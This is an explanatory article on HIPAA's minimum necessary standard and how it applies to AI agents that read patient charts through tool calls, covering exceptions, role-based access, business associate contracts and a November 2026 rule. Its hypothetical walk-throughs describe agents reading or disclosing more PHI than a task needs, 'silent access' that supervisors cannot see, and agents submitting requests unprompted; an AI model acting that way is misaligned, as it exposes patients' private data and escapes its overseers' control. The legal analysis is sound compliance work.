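# HIPAA's minimum necessary standard and AI agents' access to patient records

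## What are HIPAA, protected health information and an AI agent with tools?

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) is the US law behind most federal rules on the privacy of medical records. It required the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to issue privacy regulations if Congress did not pass a separate privacy law within three years. Congress did not pass one, and HHS published the first privacy regulation in December 2000, according to HHS's *Summary of the HIPAA Privacy Rule*. The regulation's minimum necessary standard requires organisations to make reasonable efforts to limit the patient information they use, disclose or request to what they need for the purpose.

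When HHS wrote the standard, people and fairly predictable programs read medical records. Hospitals, insurers and their contractors now also connect AI agents to their records. An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by calling other software.

### Whom HIPAA binds and what it protects

HIPAA applies to "covered entities". The current text of the regulation, eCFR's *§ 160.103 Definitions*, lists three kinds: health plans, health care clearinghouses (firms that convert billing data between formats), and health care providers who send health information electronically in connection with a standard transaction, such as an insurance claim. Using email does not make a doctor a covered entity unless the message is part of one of these transactions.

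A business associate is an outside party that handles patient information on a covered entity's behalf. *Are You a Covered Entity?*, from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, gives the examples of an administrator who helps a health plan process claims and a consultant who performs utilization reviews for a hospital. A subcontractor that handles the information for a business associate is also a business associate. The parties must sign a contract, the business associate agreement (BAA), before the information is shared. The HITECH Act, a 2009 statute, lets HHS penalise business associates directly for breaking the security rules.

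An organisation that is neither a covered entity nor a business associate does not have to comply with HIPAA, according to HHS's page for regulated organisations. Protection therefore depends on who holds the data. HIPAA covers a blood test result in a hospital's system, but generally not the same result once a patient types it into a consumer app, unless the company offers the app on a covered entity's behalf.

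Protected health information (PHI) is individually identifiable health information that a covered entity or business associate holds or sends, in any form. The information must relate to a person's health, care or payment for care, and must identify the person or provide a reasonable basis for identifying them. *Towards a HIPAA Compliant Agentic AI System in Healthcare* (Neupane, Mittal and Rahimi, 2025) includes a short sample record with a name, a date of birth, a record number, a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes, a prescription, the date of the last visit and an insurance number. All of it is PHI, including the non-medical details, because the record links them to one identifiable patient.

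The definition of protected health information excludes employment records that a covered entity keeps as an employer, most student records, and the records of people dead for more than fifty years. HIPAA also does not restrict de-identified data. An organisation can de-identify a record by having a qualified statistician make a formal determination, or by removing a specified set of identifiers, provided it does not actually know that the remaining information could identify someone.

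### The three rules

Three sets of regulations do most of the work, and the Office for Civil Rights (OCR) within HHS enforces them.

The Privacy Rule governs when an organisation may use PHI internally or disclose it to others. It permits both without the patient's written authorization when the purpose is treatment, payment, health care operations (running the organisation) or another listed purpose, such as public health. The minimum necessary standard is part of this rule.

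The Security Rule covers only electronic PHI. It requires administrative, physical and technical safeguards, including access that fits the user's role and a way to record activity in systems that hold the data. HHS designed it for both one-doctor practices and national insurers, so it does not prescribe particular products or settings.

The Breach Notification Rule applies to breaches of PHI that the organisation had not secured, for instance by encryption. According to HHS, a covered entity must tell the affected patients within 60 days of discovering the breach, report it to HHS, and alert the news media if it affects more than 500 residents of a state. A business associate must notify the covered entity.

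### How an AI agent reads a record

Providers keep patients' charts in electronic health record (EHR) software. Other programs mostly reach the chart through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard format and web interface for health data. HL7, the organisation that maintains FHIR, compares it to a records room. Each kind of information, such as an allergy, a prescription or a referral, has its own paper form and is stored in filing cabinets. Visitors can ask a clerk at the door to search for forms that match a description, copy a particular form, or add or update one. In software, each request is a line of text. To read a form, a program sends the word GET, the type of form and its number.

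The record system also has to check what a program is allowed to see. An access token is a string of characters that a program sends with each request to prove that someone has authorised it. A scope is a permission attached to the token that specifies which kinds of record the program may read or write. Oracle's *Authorization Framework* distinguishes FHIR, the interface to the record, from SMART, a companion standard through which a program gets its token. Tokens expire, which lets the record system check repeatedly that the program's access is still valid.

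A language model on its own only produces text. To read a chart it needs a surrounding program that passes its requests along and brings back the answers, and the two work in a loop:

1. The program gives the model a task, along with a list of the tools it can use and a description of each.
2. The model picks a tool and writes out a tool call: the tool's name and the details to fill in, such as a patient's number and a date range.
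3. The program sends the call to the software behind the tool, which might turn it into a FHIR search.
4. The data comes back, and the program adds it to the model's working text.
5. The model reads the enlarged text and either makes another call or writes its answer.

Many developers now build this loop on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside data and tools. The AI application contains a client, which connects to a server that offers the tools. A hospital might run one such server in front of its EHR. Model Context Protocol (2026), the maintainers' July 2026 release post, reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of the protocol's main software kits. That figure covers every industry and is weak evidence about hospitals in particular, but it makes MCP a likely route between a model and a patient's chart.

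Model Context Protocol's specification page *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them by itself, based on the user's request and its own understanding of the situation. The page also recommends that developers always give a human the ability to refuse a call, but the protocol cannot enforce this.

### One request, followed through

A clinic may need an insurer's approval, known in the US as prior authorization, before it scans a patient's knee. HHS counts a provider's efforts to get paid, such as this request, as "payment". The minimum necessary standard exempts disclosures to providers for treatment but has no such exemption for payment.

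The steps below are adapted from a walk-through by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, of how an insurer handles a request for a lumbar scan. The case is hypothetical and assumes that no safeguards are installed, and AWS sells the safeguards it recommends. The example shows where PHI can go, but not how often it goes there.

1. A staff member asks the agent to prepare the request and types in the patient's name, date of birth, insurance number and the scan the doctor ordered. The model's input contains PHI before the agent has looked anything up.
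2. The model calls a coverage tool. It needs to know whether the patient's plan is active and whether the clinic belongs to the plan's network. In the AWS version the tool returns the full member record, with Social Security number, home address and claims history. All of that is now in the tool result.
3. The program adds the result to the model's working text. A model generally carries nothing over from one step to the next, so the program sends the accumulated text again each time, and the Social Security number goes in again with it. If an outside company runs the model, the text also leaves the clinic. HIPAA's definition of disclosure includes giving an outsider access to information, whether or not a person there ever looks at it.
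4. The model searches the chart for evidence that the patient has tried other treatment first; the insurer in the AWS case wanted six weeks of it. The evidence is in the visit notes, which are free text. A note that mentions physiotherapy may also mention a drinking problem, and the tool returns the whole note.
5. The agent looks up the insurer's criteria in a collection of policy documents. There should be no PHI here at all. In the AWS example someone has uploaded a case note by mistake, and a different patient's data enters the working text.
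6. The agent saves what it has found to memory, so that it can pick up the case in a later exchange. The memory is a further copy, with its own encryption and its own rules on how long to keep things.
7. The model writes the draft, perhaps repeating identifiers that the insurer has no use for. Once the staff member submits the request, or the agent does so unprompted, the PHI in it goes to the insurer.
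8. All the while, a log has been recording the prompts, the tool calls and the responses. PHI from every earlier step can end up there.

The clinic meant to send one recipient a diagnosis, a treatment history and some coverage details. By the end, the tool results, the model's input, the agent's memory, the output and the log all contained PHI, some of it unrelated to the knee.

A supervisor who checks only the draft sees very little of this. A competent draft would leave out the Social Security number and the drinking problem, so the supervisor couldn't tell from it that the agent had read either. Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026), in *Accessed, never disclosed*, use the term "silent access" for cases where an agent retrieves PHI that never appears in its answer. The log at step 8 is the most likely place to find out what the agent read, but it is also another copy of the PHI.

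### Choices at run time, permissions in advance

Someone at the clinic decided what the agent could access before the staff member typed anything. Under HIPAA, organisations are expected to set access in advance like this. For internal uses, HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement* tells a covered entity to identify the people or groups who need PHI for their jobs, the categories of PHI they need, and the conditions on their access. It does not require case-by-case review of each use. For example, a clinic can write a policy that lets its billing staff see coverage details and visit notes, then set up their accounts to match.

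Technical permissions work similarly. A scope usually covers a kind of record for a person or for a whole program. In HL7's *SMART App Launch*, which specifies these permissions, an app that a user has authorised can receive a scope for the records that user can see. A background program with no user present can receive one for all the data it is configured to reach. Neither scope limits access to records about a particular medical problem, such as a knee injury. An agent with permission to read visit notes can read the note on physiotherapy and, with the same token, a psychiatric consultation from years before.

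This gap existed before AI. A billing clerk with access to the chart also decides which notes to open, and can open the wrong ones. But HIPAA requires the clerk's employer to train its workforce and punish those who break its privacy policies. With conventional software, a programmer fixes the queries in advance, so a privacy officer can read them before the software goes live. An AI agent can choose what to open, as the clerk can, but neither control works on it in its usual form. Nobody can discipline the agent, and nobody can list its queries beforehand, because the model composes them as it goes. Neupane and colleagues similarly argue that permissions tied to fixed roles are too static for agents whose needs change from task to task. They add that free-text notes make fine-grained limits hard to enforce.

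One could ask whether the task required each tool call. Lee and colleagues measured agents against that test, which they describe as stricter than the legal standard and something an institution may choose to impose. Under the Privacy Rule, an agent could open a note it didn't need and still be within the access that the clinic's written policy allows.

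## What does the minimum necessary standard require, and when does it apply?

The minimum necessary standard appears in two sections of the Privacy Rule. 45 CFR 164.502(b) sets the general duty and lists the exceptions. 45 CFR 164.514(d) sets the compliance requirements, which differ for uses, disclosures and requests. An AI agent can use, disclose and request patient information in one task, so an agent preparing a request for a knee scan may face different requirements from one tool call to the next.

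### The general duty

The duty to make reasonable efforts applies when an organisation uses or discloses PHI, or requests it from another covered entity or a business associate. Since 2013, the duty has applied directly to business associates. An agent that asks the patient a question is not making such a request, because the patient is neither a covered entity nor a business associate.

The standard limits how much PHI an organisation handles. The organisation must first satisfy the other parts of the Privacy Rule that determine whether it may handle the PHI at all. A hospital that gives a drug company a list of patients for marketing, without the patients' authorization, breaks the Privacy Rule even if the list contains only names.

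The regulation sets no numerical limit on records or fields. HHS drew the standard from confidentiality codes already in common use, and its guidance describes the requirements as flexible enough for any covered entity's circumstances. Each organisation must write policies that suit its own business and workforce, so two hospitals could give the same agent different access and both comply, if each had good reasons for its choice.

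### Uses inside the organisation

Section 164.514(d)(2) governs internal uses of PHI. It requires a covered entity to set in advance which roles may access PHI, which categories they may access, and under what conditions, and then to make reasonable efforts to limit its workforce's access accordingly.

A written policy alone does not satisfy this requirement. Suppose the clinic's policy gives billing staff coverage details and orthopaedic notes, but the billing agent's access token opens every note in the chart. Even before the agent makes a tool call, the clinic has failed to limit access as its policy provides. Whether it has broken the rule depends on what efforts were reasonable. A small practice whose EHR software cannot separate one department's notes from another's has a better excuse than a hospital that never changed the default setting.

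The regulation does not list the conditions an organisation might set on access. A hospital could allow access only to the charts of patients with an open claim, or only while a patient is on the ward. Such conditions bring role-based access closer to what a particular task needs, and a hospital can use them to limit an AI agent's access without waiting for new law.

Paragraph (d)(2) refers to persons in the workforce, and an AI agent is not a person. The most natural reading is that an agent is limited to the role of the people it serves, so an agent working for billing clerks should access only the patient information the clerks may access. But HHS wrote the paragraph long before such agents existed, and its wording does not settle whether this reading is correct.

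### Disclosures and requests

Paragraph (d)(3) governs disclosures. The covered entity must have a policy, which can be a standard protocol, that limits the PHI in each type of routine disclosure to the amount reasonably necessary. It doesn't then have to review those disclosures individually. For any other disclosure, the covered entity must develop criteria for limiting the PHI and review each case against them. Paragraph (d)(4) makes the same distinction for the covered entity's own requests for PHI.

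A clinic that asks insurers every week to approve scans can list in its protocol what goes into each request: the member number, diagnosis, examination findings and record of earlier treatment. Staff can then send these requests without further review. If an insurer's fraud investigators ask for three years of one patient's notes, the protocol does not cover it, and the clinic has to review that request individually.

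An agent can cause a clinic to make a disclosure that its protocol does not cover, without anyone reviewing or noticing it. For example, the agent might attach a psychiatric consultation to records sent under a protocol for knee scans because the consultation happened to appear in its search results.

HHS addressed how far software can apply the standard in a December 2008 answer, *How may the HIPAA Privacy Rule’s minimum necessary standard apply*, though it was not considering language models. The answer concerns health information organizations, which run networks for exchanging records between hospitals, insurers and others. HHS accepted that a network can automate the standard for routine disclosures and requests through standard protocols, business rules and standardised data. It added that unusual or complicated cases "may not lend themselves to automation", so an organisation may have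 to consider each one separately.

In 2008, automation mostly meant fixed rules. A current language model can read an unusual request and compare it with written criteria, and the regulation requires an individual review but does not require a human to do it. A hospital could therefore argue that a second model may review the first one's disclosures. The 2008 answer makes this argument risky, and a hospital that relied on the argument would at least need to show that the review worked.

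### The entire record

Under paragraph (d)(5), an organisation may not use, disclose or request an entire medical record unless it has specifically justified the whole record as the amount reasonably necessary. This rule covers internal uses, disclosures and requests, but only those to which the minimum necessary standard applies.

HHS's *Minimum Necessary*, a list of frequently asked questions, confirms that a covered entity needs no case-by-case justification if its policies document that the entire record is reasonably necessary for certain identified purposes. For example, a hospital could cover every anaesthetist and every operation by stating in its policy that anaesthetists need the full chart before an operation because an old reaction to a drug could appear anywhere in it.

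Under the regulation, how much of a patient's chart an agent may access depends on what the purpose requires. Developers often find it easiest to load the whole chart into a model's context and have the model pick out what is relevant, but ease of construction is a poor justification for that access. Summarising a long illness for a specialist plausibly requires the whole chart, but billing for one visit does not. A policy that gave a billing agent the entire record because the tool returns nothing smaller would be hard to defend.

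HHS's guidance does not address a record that an agent assembles in pieces. Forty tool calls, each for a different kind of entry, can leave the entire chart in the model's context even though no single call retrieves all of it. Paragraph (d)(5) refers to the record, not the size of any query, so on its wording an organisation would need the same written justification for the forty calls as for a single call that retrieves the whole chart.

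### Relying on the other party's request

The organisation that holds the records often cannot tell how much the recipient needs. Paragraph (d)(3) therefore lets it treat a request as the minimum necessary, provided that this is reasonable in the circumstances, when the request comes from one of the following:

- a public official or agency that states that the information is the minimum necessary for a permitted purpose, such as public health
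- another covered entity
- a professional who belongs to the organisation's workforce or is its business associate, and who makes the same statement about the stated purpose
- a researcher with the appropriate documents from an institutional review board or privacy board, the committees that vet research on patients and their data

An insurer is a covered entity, so when it asks for evidence to approve a knee scan, the clinic can generally treat that evidence as the minimum necessary. This doesn't extend to extra notes that the clinic's agent adds. The clinic can also refuse a request, because HHS lets the disclosing organisation decide for itself what is necessary. Relying on a plainly excessive request, such as a demand for a full psychiatric history before a knee scan, would not be reasonable.

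The party requesting PHI has its own duty to ask for no more than it needs. This duty matters because several parties may rely on the same request. In the 2008 answer, HHS allowed an exchange network's business associate agreement to instruct the network to also rely on covered entities' requests, where appropriate. If an insurer's agent asks for too much, the network may pass the request on and the hospital may fill it, each reasonably trusting the party before it. Only the insurer will then have considered how much PHI the purpose requires, and it may have left that judgment to the agent.

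It is also unclear how much a hospital should rely on a software agent's statement that it is requesting only the minimum necessary information. A consultant who says this has presumably considered whether it is true. An agent could attach the same statement to every request, and a hospital that knew this would have less reason to rely on it.

### The exceptions

Section 164.502(b)(2), before any change that the November 2026 rule makes to it, lists six cases in which the standard does not apply:

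1. disclosures to a health care provider for treatment, and requests by a provider for treatment
2. disclosures to the individual whose information it is
3. uses or disclosures that the individual has authorized
4. disclosures to HHS for enforcement
5. uses or disclosures that other law requires
6. uses or disclosures that an organisation needs to make to comply with HIPAA's own administrative rules

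The last of these exceptions is important for billing. HIPAA prescribes standard electronic formats for insurance claims and certain other transactions. According to HHS, the exception covers every data element that such a format requires, including those required only in particular situations. A billing agent that fills in a mandatory field on a claim need not consider whether the insurer could manage without it. The standard does apply to any optional fields the agent fills in and any visit note it attaches.

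The exceptions apply only to the minimum necessary standard. The Security Rule and the rest of the Privacy Rule still apply, so a hospital that sends a record to another hospital for treatment must protect it in transit. An authorization also covers only the disclosure it describes, so a patient's authorization to release X-rays to a lawyer doesn't allow an agent to send the chart.

### Treatment is only partly exempt

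The first exception covers disclosures to a provider for treatment and requests by a provider for treatment. It does not cover uses for treatment, meaning the handling of PHI inside the organisation. People often summarise the exception too broadly as "treatment is exempt", and Lee and colleagues write in passing that the standard "exempts treatment".

The omission looks deliberate, because the exceptions for authorized and legally required handling explicitly cover "uses or disclosures." HHS guidance also fits this reading, since it illustrates the role-based rule for internal uses with a hospital policy that lets doctors, nurses and others involved in treatment see the entire record, as needed. The hospital would not need such a policy if internal treatment uses were exempt.

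For doctors, the difference is small in practice. A hospital can comply by giving the people who treat a patient access to the full chart and stating why. Doctors don't have to justify each page they read. But the hospital must decide who counts as involved in treatment and what they need, and that decision also covers an agent that serves doctors. A hospital that skipped this step because "treatment is exempt" would have no policy to support its agent's access to full charts.

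The exception also depends on who receives the PHI. It covers a hospital's disclosure to a patient's new cardiologist but not to an insurer, even if the insurer's nurse wants to help with the patient's care, because an insurer is not a provider. A company that runs an AI model is ordinarily not a provider either. If a hospital's summarising agent sends chart text to an outside company's model, then by the wording of the exception the standard still applies to that disclosure, even though its purpose is treatment, and the hospital would need a protocol for what it sends.

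An organisation may go further than the law requires. In its 2008 answer, HHS noted that members of an exchange network may apply the standard's concepts to treatment exchanges and adopt policies limiting what they include.

### Five tasks for an agent

The table applies the text to five common tasks, assuming that a provider runs the agent for the purpose given.

| The agent's task | What it does in HIPAA's terms | Does the standard apply? | In which form |
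|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising a chart for the treating doctor | Internal use for treatment | Yes | Role-based limits. The policy may open the entire record to treating staff if it explains why. No review of each use. |
| Fetching records from another hospital for treatment | Request by a provider; the reply is a disclosure to a provider | No, for either hospital | None for the exchange. Role-based limits apply once the records arrive and people or agents read them. |
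| Seeking an insurer's approval | Internal use, then disclosure to a health plan, for payment | Yes | Role-based limits on what the agent reads. A protocol for what it sends, or individual review of an unusual case. The provider may reasonably rely on the insurer's request. Data elements that a standard transaction requires are exempt. |
| Billing | Internal use, then disclosure to a health plan, for payment | Yes, except for required data elements | Role-based limits on what the agent reads. A protocol for optional fields and attachments. |
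| Answering the patient | Disclosure to the individual | Not to the answer | None for what the agent tells the patient. Role-based limits are the safer assumption for what it reads on the way. |

A small change in the facts can move a task to another row. If the agent fetches records from another hospital to settle a disputed bill, the purpose is payment, and the standard applies to both the request and the reply. If the hospital reuses a chart summary to measure its doctors' performance, that use is for health care operations, and the role that covered the doctor's reading may not extend to the quality department.

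For the exception in the last row, the regulation exempts "uses or disclosures made to the individual", whereas HHS's guidance mentions only disclosures. An agent's search through the chart is arguably part of a use made to the patient, but this argument weakens as the search moves away from the patient's question. If a patient asks when her next appointment is, that does not entitle the scheduling software to search her whole chart. The exception also covers only patients receiving their own information, so the clinic cannot rely on it if the agent opens another patient's chart by mistake or the caller turns out to be a neighbour.

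### Must each tool call be necessary?

The text leaves room for a dispute about internal uses. On one view, every tool call must pass the test by itself, so an agent violates the standard whenever it reads more than its task needs, such as a full chart for a narrow task. On the other view, the organisation complies if it has limited the role properly, whatever the agent opens within that role. Lee and colleagues take the second view of the law, arguing that organisations implement the standard through role-based access rather than review of each request.

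The general duty gives the per-call view some support. Section 164.502(b)(1) ties the limit to the intended purpose of "the use", in the singular, and HIPAA's definition of use includes examining information inside the organisation. So each time an agent reads a note, it uses information for a purpose, and one can ask whether that purpose required the note. If the regulation contained only this general duty, the per-call view would probably be the better one.

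Section 164.514(d) sets out how a covered entity meets the duty. For internal uses, the entity must identify which roles need access, to which categories of information, and under what conditions. HHS has stated that entities do not need to review each use. Its 1999 proposal was closer to a per-use test and would have required organisations to make minimum necessary determinations individually, within the limits of their technology. The final regulation replaced this with role-based limits for internal uses.

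HHS confirms that an organisation may use a patient's entire record without a case-by-case justification, so long as its policies document the need. Reading the full chart is therefore not a violation in itself, but it is one if no policy justifies it for that purpose.

Even so, an agent's role does not justify everything its technical permissions allow. The regulation grants access to people who need PHI "to carry out their duties". If the billing agent opens the chart of a patient who has no bill, the clinic cannot claim a billing purpose, even though the agent's token allowed the call. Similarly, when a hospital employee looks up a celebrity's chart out of curiosity, that is an impermissible use even though the employee's account permits it.

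The role-based answer also applies only within the organisation. Paragraphs (d)(3) and (d)(4) require individual review when an agent sends PHI outside the organisation, or requests it from another one, for a payment or operations purpose that no protocol covers. The legal test for those calls is close to per-call necessity. Lee and colleagues' description of the standard fits internal uses, including the record lookups in their experiment, but it is too general for agents that also deal with insurers and other hospitals.

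If a hospital adopts per-call necessity as its own rule, that rule may acquire legal force. Paragraph (d)(2) requires reasonable efforts to limit access according to the conditions the organisation has set. If the hospital's policy allows the agent to open a note only when the task requires it, the hospital arguably has to make reasonable efforts to enforce that condition. A hospital that sets this condition but never checks whether the agent meets it could be worse off than if it had adopted a more modest policy.

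One could also argue that "reasonable efforts" should mean more for software than for people, because a program can check each tool call before it runs, whereas a supervisor could never have approved each page a clerk turned. Lee and colleagues found that such checks worked well for one model when the program knew which tasks needed identifying details. The 1999 proposal tied individual determinations to what an organisation's technology could manage, which suggests that HHS saw cost as a main obstacle. But under HHS's published guidance, organisations still have no duty to review each use, and they are entitled to rely on that guidance. HHS also committed in the guidance to monitor how the standard works and consider revisions, with the stated aim of not hindering timely access to care.

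### The HITECH Act and the missing guidance

In section 13405(b) of the HITECH Act of 2009, Congress added that a covered entity complies with the standard only if it limits PHI, to the extent practicable, to a limited data set or, if it needs more, to the minimum necessary. A limited data set is PHI without names, street addresses, telephone numbers, Social Security numbers, medical record numbers and certain other direct identifiers. It may include dates, towns and ZIP codes, so it is still PHI and HIPAA protects it.

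The Act also directed HHS to issue guidance within eighteen months, by August 2010, on what constitutes the minimum necessary. The limited data set provision would lapse once HHS issued that guidance, but HHS appears never to have issued it. The main HHS guidance page lists its last revision as April 2003 and a review in July 2013, and it does not mention limited data sets. If HHS has issued none, the provision is still in force.

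The provision has modest force. The words "if needed" let an organisation use identifiers whenever the purpose calls for them, as when an insurer must identify a patient to approve a scan, and the Act preserves the exceptions in section 164.502(b)(2). For some other tasks, the provision suggests starting with records that leave out direct identifiers. An agent that looks for patterns in a clinic's missed appointments, or compares treatment times across wards, can usually work without names. An agent could also complete the tasks that Lee and colleagues call clinical reasoning using only de-identified clinical information. A hospital whose tools return names and record numbers by default for such work would have to explain why leaving them out was not practicable.

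The provision is also relevant to the dispute over tool calls but does not resolve it. It applies to uses as well as to disclosures and requests, so Congress wanted organisations to consider identifiers even for internal work. It does not require them to do so each time, and an organisation could comply by configuring a tool once.

### The Privacy Rule of November 2026

HHS published a substantial revision of the Privacy Rule on 19 November 2026 (91 Fed. Reg. 74848), having proposed the changes in January 2021. It takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services* (B-338944), a procedural report issued on 3 December by GAO, Congress's audit office. Much of the revision concerns patients' access to their own records, including through apps. The parts relevant to the minimum necessary standard concern care coordination and case management, which means arranging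 a patient's care across different organisations.

The 2021 proposal included a new exception to the standard for disclosures to health plans to coordinate an individual patient's care. The National Committee on Vital and Health Statistics, which advises HHS, described the exception in its April 2026 meeting summary (NCVHS, 2026). It would not have covered population-based work, such as an insurer's programme for all its members with diabetes. The proposal would also have clarified that both kinds of work count as health care operations when a health plan does them.

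It is unconfirmed whether HHS adopted that exception in the final rule. Publication of the rule is not enough to confirm it, since agencies often drop or narrow parts of a proposal. If HHS did adopt the exception, it should appear in the list in section 164.502(b)(2).

Suppose an insurer's care manager uses an agent to gather information from hospitals about a member with heart failure. Without the exception, each hospital needs a protocol that limits what it sends, or must review the request individually, though it may reasonably rely on what the insurer asks for. With the exception as NCVHS described it, a hospital could send the full chart without considering how much the care manager needed. NCVHS's description mentions only disclosures, and the insurer's internal use of the chart would be a separate matter.

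HHS did adopt a new permission to disclose PHI for care coordination. The fullest account is in *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records* (Gayed, 2026), an investors' newsletter and so a weak source for the details. The permission, at 45 CFR 164.506(c)(6), lets covered entities disclose PHI without the patient's authorization to social services agencies, community-based organisations, providers of home and community-based services, and similar third parties. The purpose must be care coordination or case management for an individual. Gayed gives the example of an insurer that wants to talk to a housing agency about a patient with diabetes who keeps missing appointments because of a housing problem.

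Permission to disclose patient information does not by itself remove the limit on how much may be disclosed. The treatment exception would not apply to disclosures to a housing agency, because the agency is not a health care provider. Unless the final rule provides otherwise, the insurer's agent could tell the agency that the patient needs a stable address and somewhere to keep insulin cold, but would have to leave out the rest of the chart. An organisation may also have no protocol for such disclosures because they are new to it, in which case somebody has to review each one.

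Organisations have until mid-July 2027 to comply. Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, puts the deadline at 180 days after the rule takes effect, which falls on Sunday 18 July. Gayed gives the date as Monday 19 July.

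## What is an AI agent in HIPAA's terms, and which contracts does it need?

HIPAA's regulations have no category for AI agents. They treat an agent as software, and the organisations that run it or handle patient data for it bear the duties that come with its access. This conclusion follows from how the regulations define four terms.

### Workforce, person, user and business associate

A hospital might want to treat its agent as a member of staff, because HHS wrote the role-based limits on internal access for staff. The current text in eCFR defines a workforce as "employees, volunteers, trainees, and other persons" whose work an organisation directly controls, whether or not it pays them. The phrase "other persons" implies that everyone on the list is a person, so an agent would have to be one too. An agent does fit much of the rest of the definition, since it works for the hospital without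 pay and the hospital can control it more tightly than any trainee.

The regulation defines a person as "a natural person (meaning a human being who is born alive)", a trust or estate, a partnership, a corporation, "or other entity, public or private". A language model is not a natural person, whether or not the words about birth still have legal force. Those words come from a 2024 rule on reproductive health care, which the American Medical Association's *HIPAA Privacy Rule to Support Reproductive Health Care Privacy* (2024) summarises. A federal court in Texas vacated most of that rule in June 2025, according to HHS's *Regulatory Initiatives*, but eCFR still displayed the words in July 2026.

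The remaining term, "other entity", ends a list of bodies that the law already recognises as having rights and duties. Software has neither, and HHS could not collect a penalty from it, though one could argue that an agent with its own name and account is an entity of some sort.

The Security Rule also uses the word "entity", defining a user in section 164.304 as "a person or entity with authorized access". The rule requires a unique name or number for each user. If an agent is not an entity, this requirement covers the clerk who runs the agent but not the agent itself. A hospital still has a practical reason to give the agent its own identifier, because otherwise it may be unable to tell the agent's access to records from the clerk's.

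A business associate must also be a person, specifically one outside a covered entity's workforce who "creates, receives, maintains, or transmits" PHI on the entity's behalf for a function that HIPAA regulates. The agent therefore cannot be a business associate, but the company that operates it can.

Whether a hospital needs a contract depends on who handles the data, however capable the software is. A hospital that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers, with its own staff, has no outside party to contract with. If it buys the same agent as an online service, the seller is a business associate. A company that sells the software and never handles PHI is not a business associate, but it may become one if its engineers later log in to fix a fault and can see patients' charts. An engineer who works on site under the hospital's direct control could count as part of the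 hospital's workforce.

### Granting access to a program

The role-based rule in section 164.514(d)(2) covers people in the workforce, while the Security Rule also covers programs. Under section 164.312(a)(1), systems that hold electronic PHI must keep out any person or program to which the organisation has not given access rights. Those rights come from section 164.308(a)(4), which requires policies for authorising access that are consistent with the Privacy Rule, but mentions programs mainly as a way for users to reach the data.

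Together, these provisions let a hospital apply the rules to an agent. Someone with authority must grant the agent access, and its developers can't rely on an account just because it works. The grant must also comply with the minimum necessary standard, so the hospital needs a permitted purpose for that access. In practice, the purpose comes from the job of the people the agent serves.

The general duty in section 164.502(b) applies whenever a covered entity uses PHI, with whatever tool, so some limit applies to software. The form of that limit is uncertain because the Privacy Rule has no role-based requirement for software. A vendor could object that the grant therefore has nothing to be consistent with, but this objection is weak because the general duty already requires a limit.

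Hospitals can set up the access in two main ways. The agent can work through the clerk's login, in which case the record system limits it to the clerk's permissions. Or it can have its own account, and the hospital then has to decide what that account may open.

A separate account creates a problem if several departments share the agent. Suppose nurses and billing clerks use the same assistant, and its account can open everything that either group needs. A clerk who asks about a patient can then learn things from nursing notes that the clerk's own login would block. This is a violation whatever the agent's legal status, because the clerk is undoubtedly a member of the workforce and the hospital has failed to limit the clerk's access. The hospital can avoid the violation by making the agent's permissions depend on who is asking.

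Some agents run overnight without a request from a user. The hospital has to define the purpose of these runs itself, such as checking the day's claims for missing codes, and it would be sensible to make a named employee responsible for the agents' access.

These Security Rule provisions are likely to stay in force for some time. HHS proposed revising the rule in January 2025, but its regulatory agenda now lists the final version for July 2027. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects HHS to adopt only some of the proposals, probably the less controversial ones (*HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes*, 2026).

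### The chain of contracts

Suppose a hospital buys an agent that prepares requests for insurers' approval. The agent vendor rents servers from a cloud host and sends text to another company's language model. A fourth company operates the tool server that searches the hospital's charts.

The hospital needs a BAA with the agent vendor, and the vendor needs one with each subcontractor to which it gives work involving PHI. HHS made these subcontractors business associates in their own right when it amended the rules in January 2013. Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations* reproduces the HHS commentary on the amendments. The hospital does not need a BAA with the vendor's subcontractors, so it may have no direct contract with the company whose model reads its charts.

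| Company | What it does with PHI | Who signs a BAA with it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent vendor | Runs the agent, and may store its memory and logs | The hospital |
| Model provider | Receives the prompts and tool results, and returns text | The agent vendor, or the hospital if it buys the model access itself |
| Cloud host | Stores or processes data for one of the other companies | Whichever company rents the servers |
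| Tool server operator | Receives the agent's queries and returns chart data | Whoever hired it: the hospital or the agent vendor |
| Insurer receiving the request | Uses the PHI to decide on payment | Nobody, because it receives the PHI as a health plan and does not act for the hospital |

If the model provider rents servers from a cloud host, it needs a BAA with that host as well. A company that handles PHI for the hospital is a business associate even without a BAA, because its status depends on what it does. The missing contract is itself a violation. In an April 2026 speech, OCR director Paula Stannard listed the exposure of PHI where no BAA is in place among the key risks of AI, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the 43rd National HIPAA Summit* (2026). A nurse who pastes a chart into a personal chatbot account creates this exposure.

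Model providers sometimes offer to keep no copy of the text they process. This lowers the risk to patients, but the provider still needs a BAA, because the definition of a business associate covers a company that "receives" PHI as well as one that "maintains" it. A model provider also does not much resemble a telephone company, which only carries messages, because the provider's computers analyse the text and write a reply.

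### Hosts that cannot read the data

Cloud companies used to have a better argument that they were not business associates. If a customer encrypts its files and keeps the key, the host cannot read what it stores. Lawyers and cloud companies disagreed about whether such a host was a business associate (ZwillGen, *HIPAA and the Cloud*, 2016).

Under OCR guidance of 7 October 2016, a cloud company that creates, receives, maintains or transmits electronic PHI for a covered entity is a business associate. Bricker's *OCR releases HIPAA guidance on cloud computing services* quotes the guidance: "Lacking an encryption key does not exempt" the company from that status. OCR calls hosting without the key a "no-view" service, so a no-view host that stores an agent's encrypted memory needs a BAA with whoever rents the storage.

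The guidance lets a cloud host and its customer divide some of the work. Password Protected's *Cloud Hosts Are Business Associates Under HIPAA Security Rule* (2016) explains that, for a no-view service, one party's measures can satisfy certain Security Rule requirements for both. If the customer alone decides who can decrypt the files, it can reasonably verify users' identities while the host protects the servers. Customers also have to understand the cloud service well enough to carry out their own risk analysis.

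A model provider can rarely be a no-view host, because a language model ordinarily needs readable text. Some providers run models inside protected hardware meant to keep their own staff from seeing the text. Such a provider would still be a business associate under the reasoning of the 2016 guidance.

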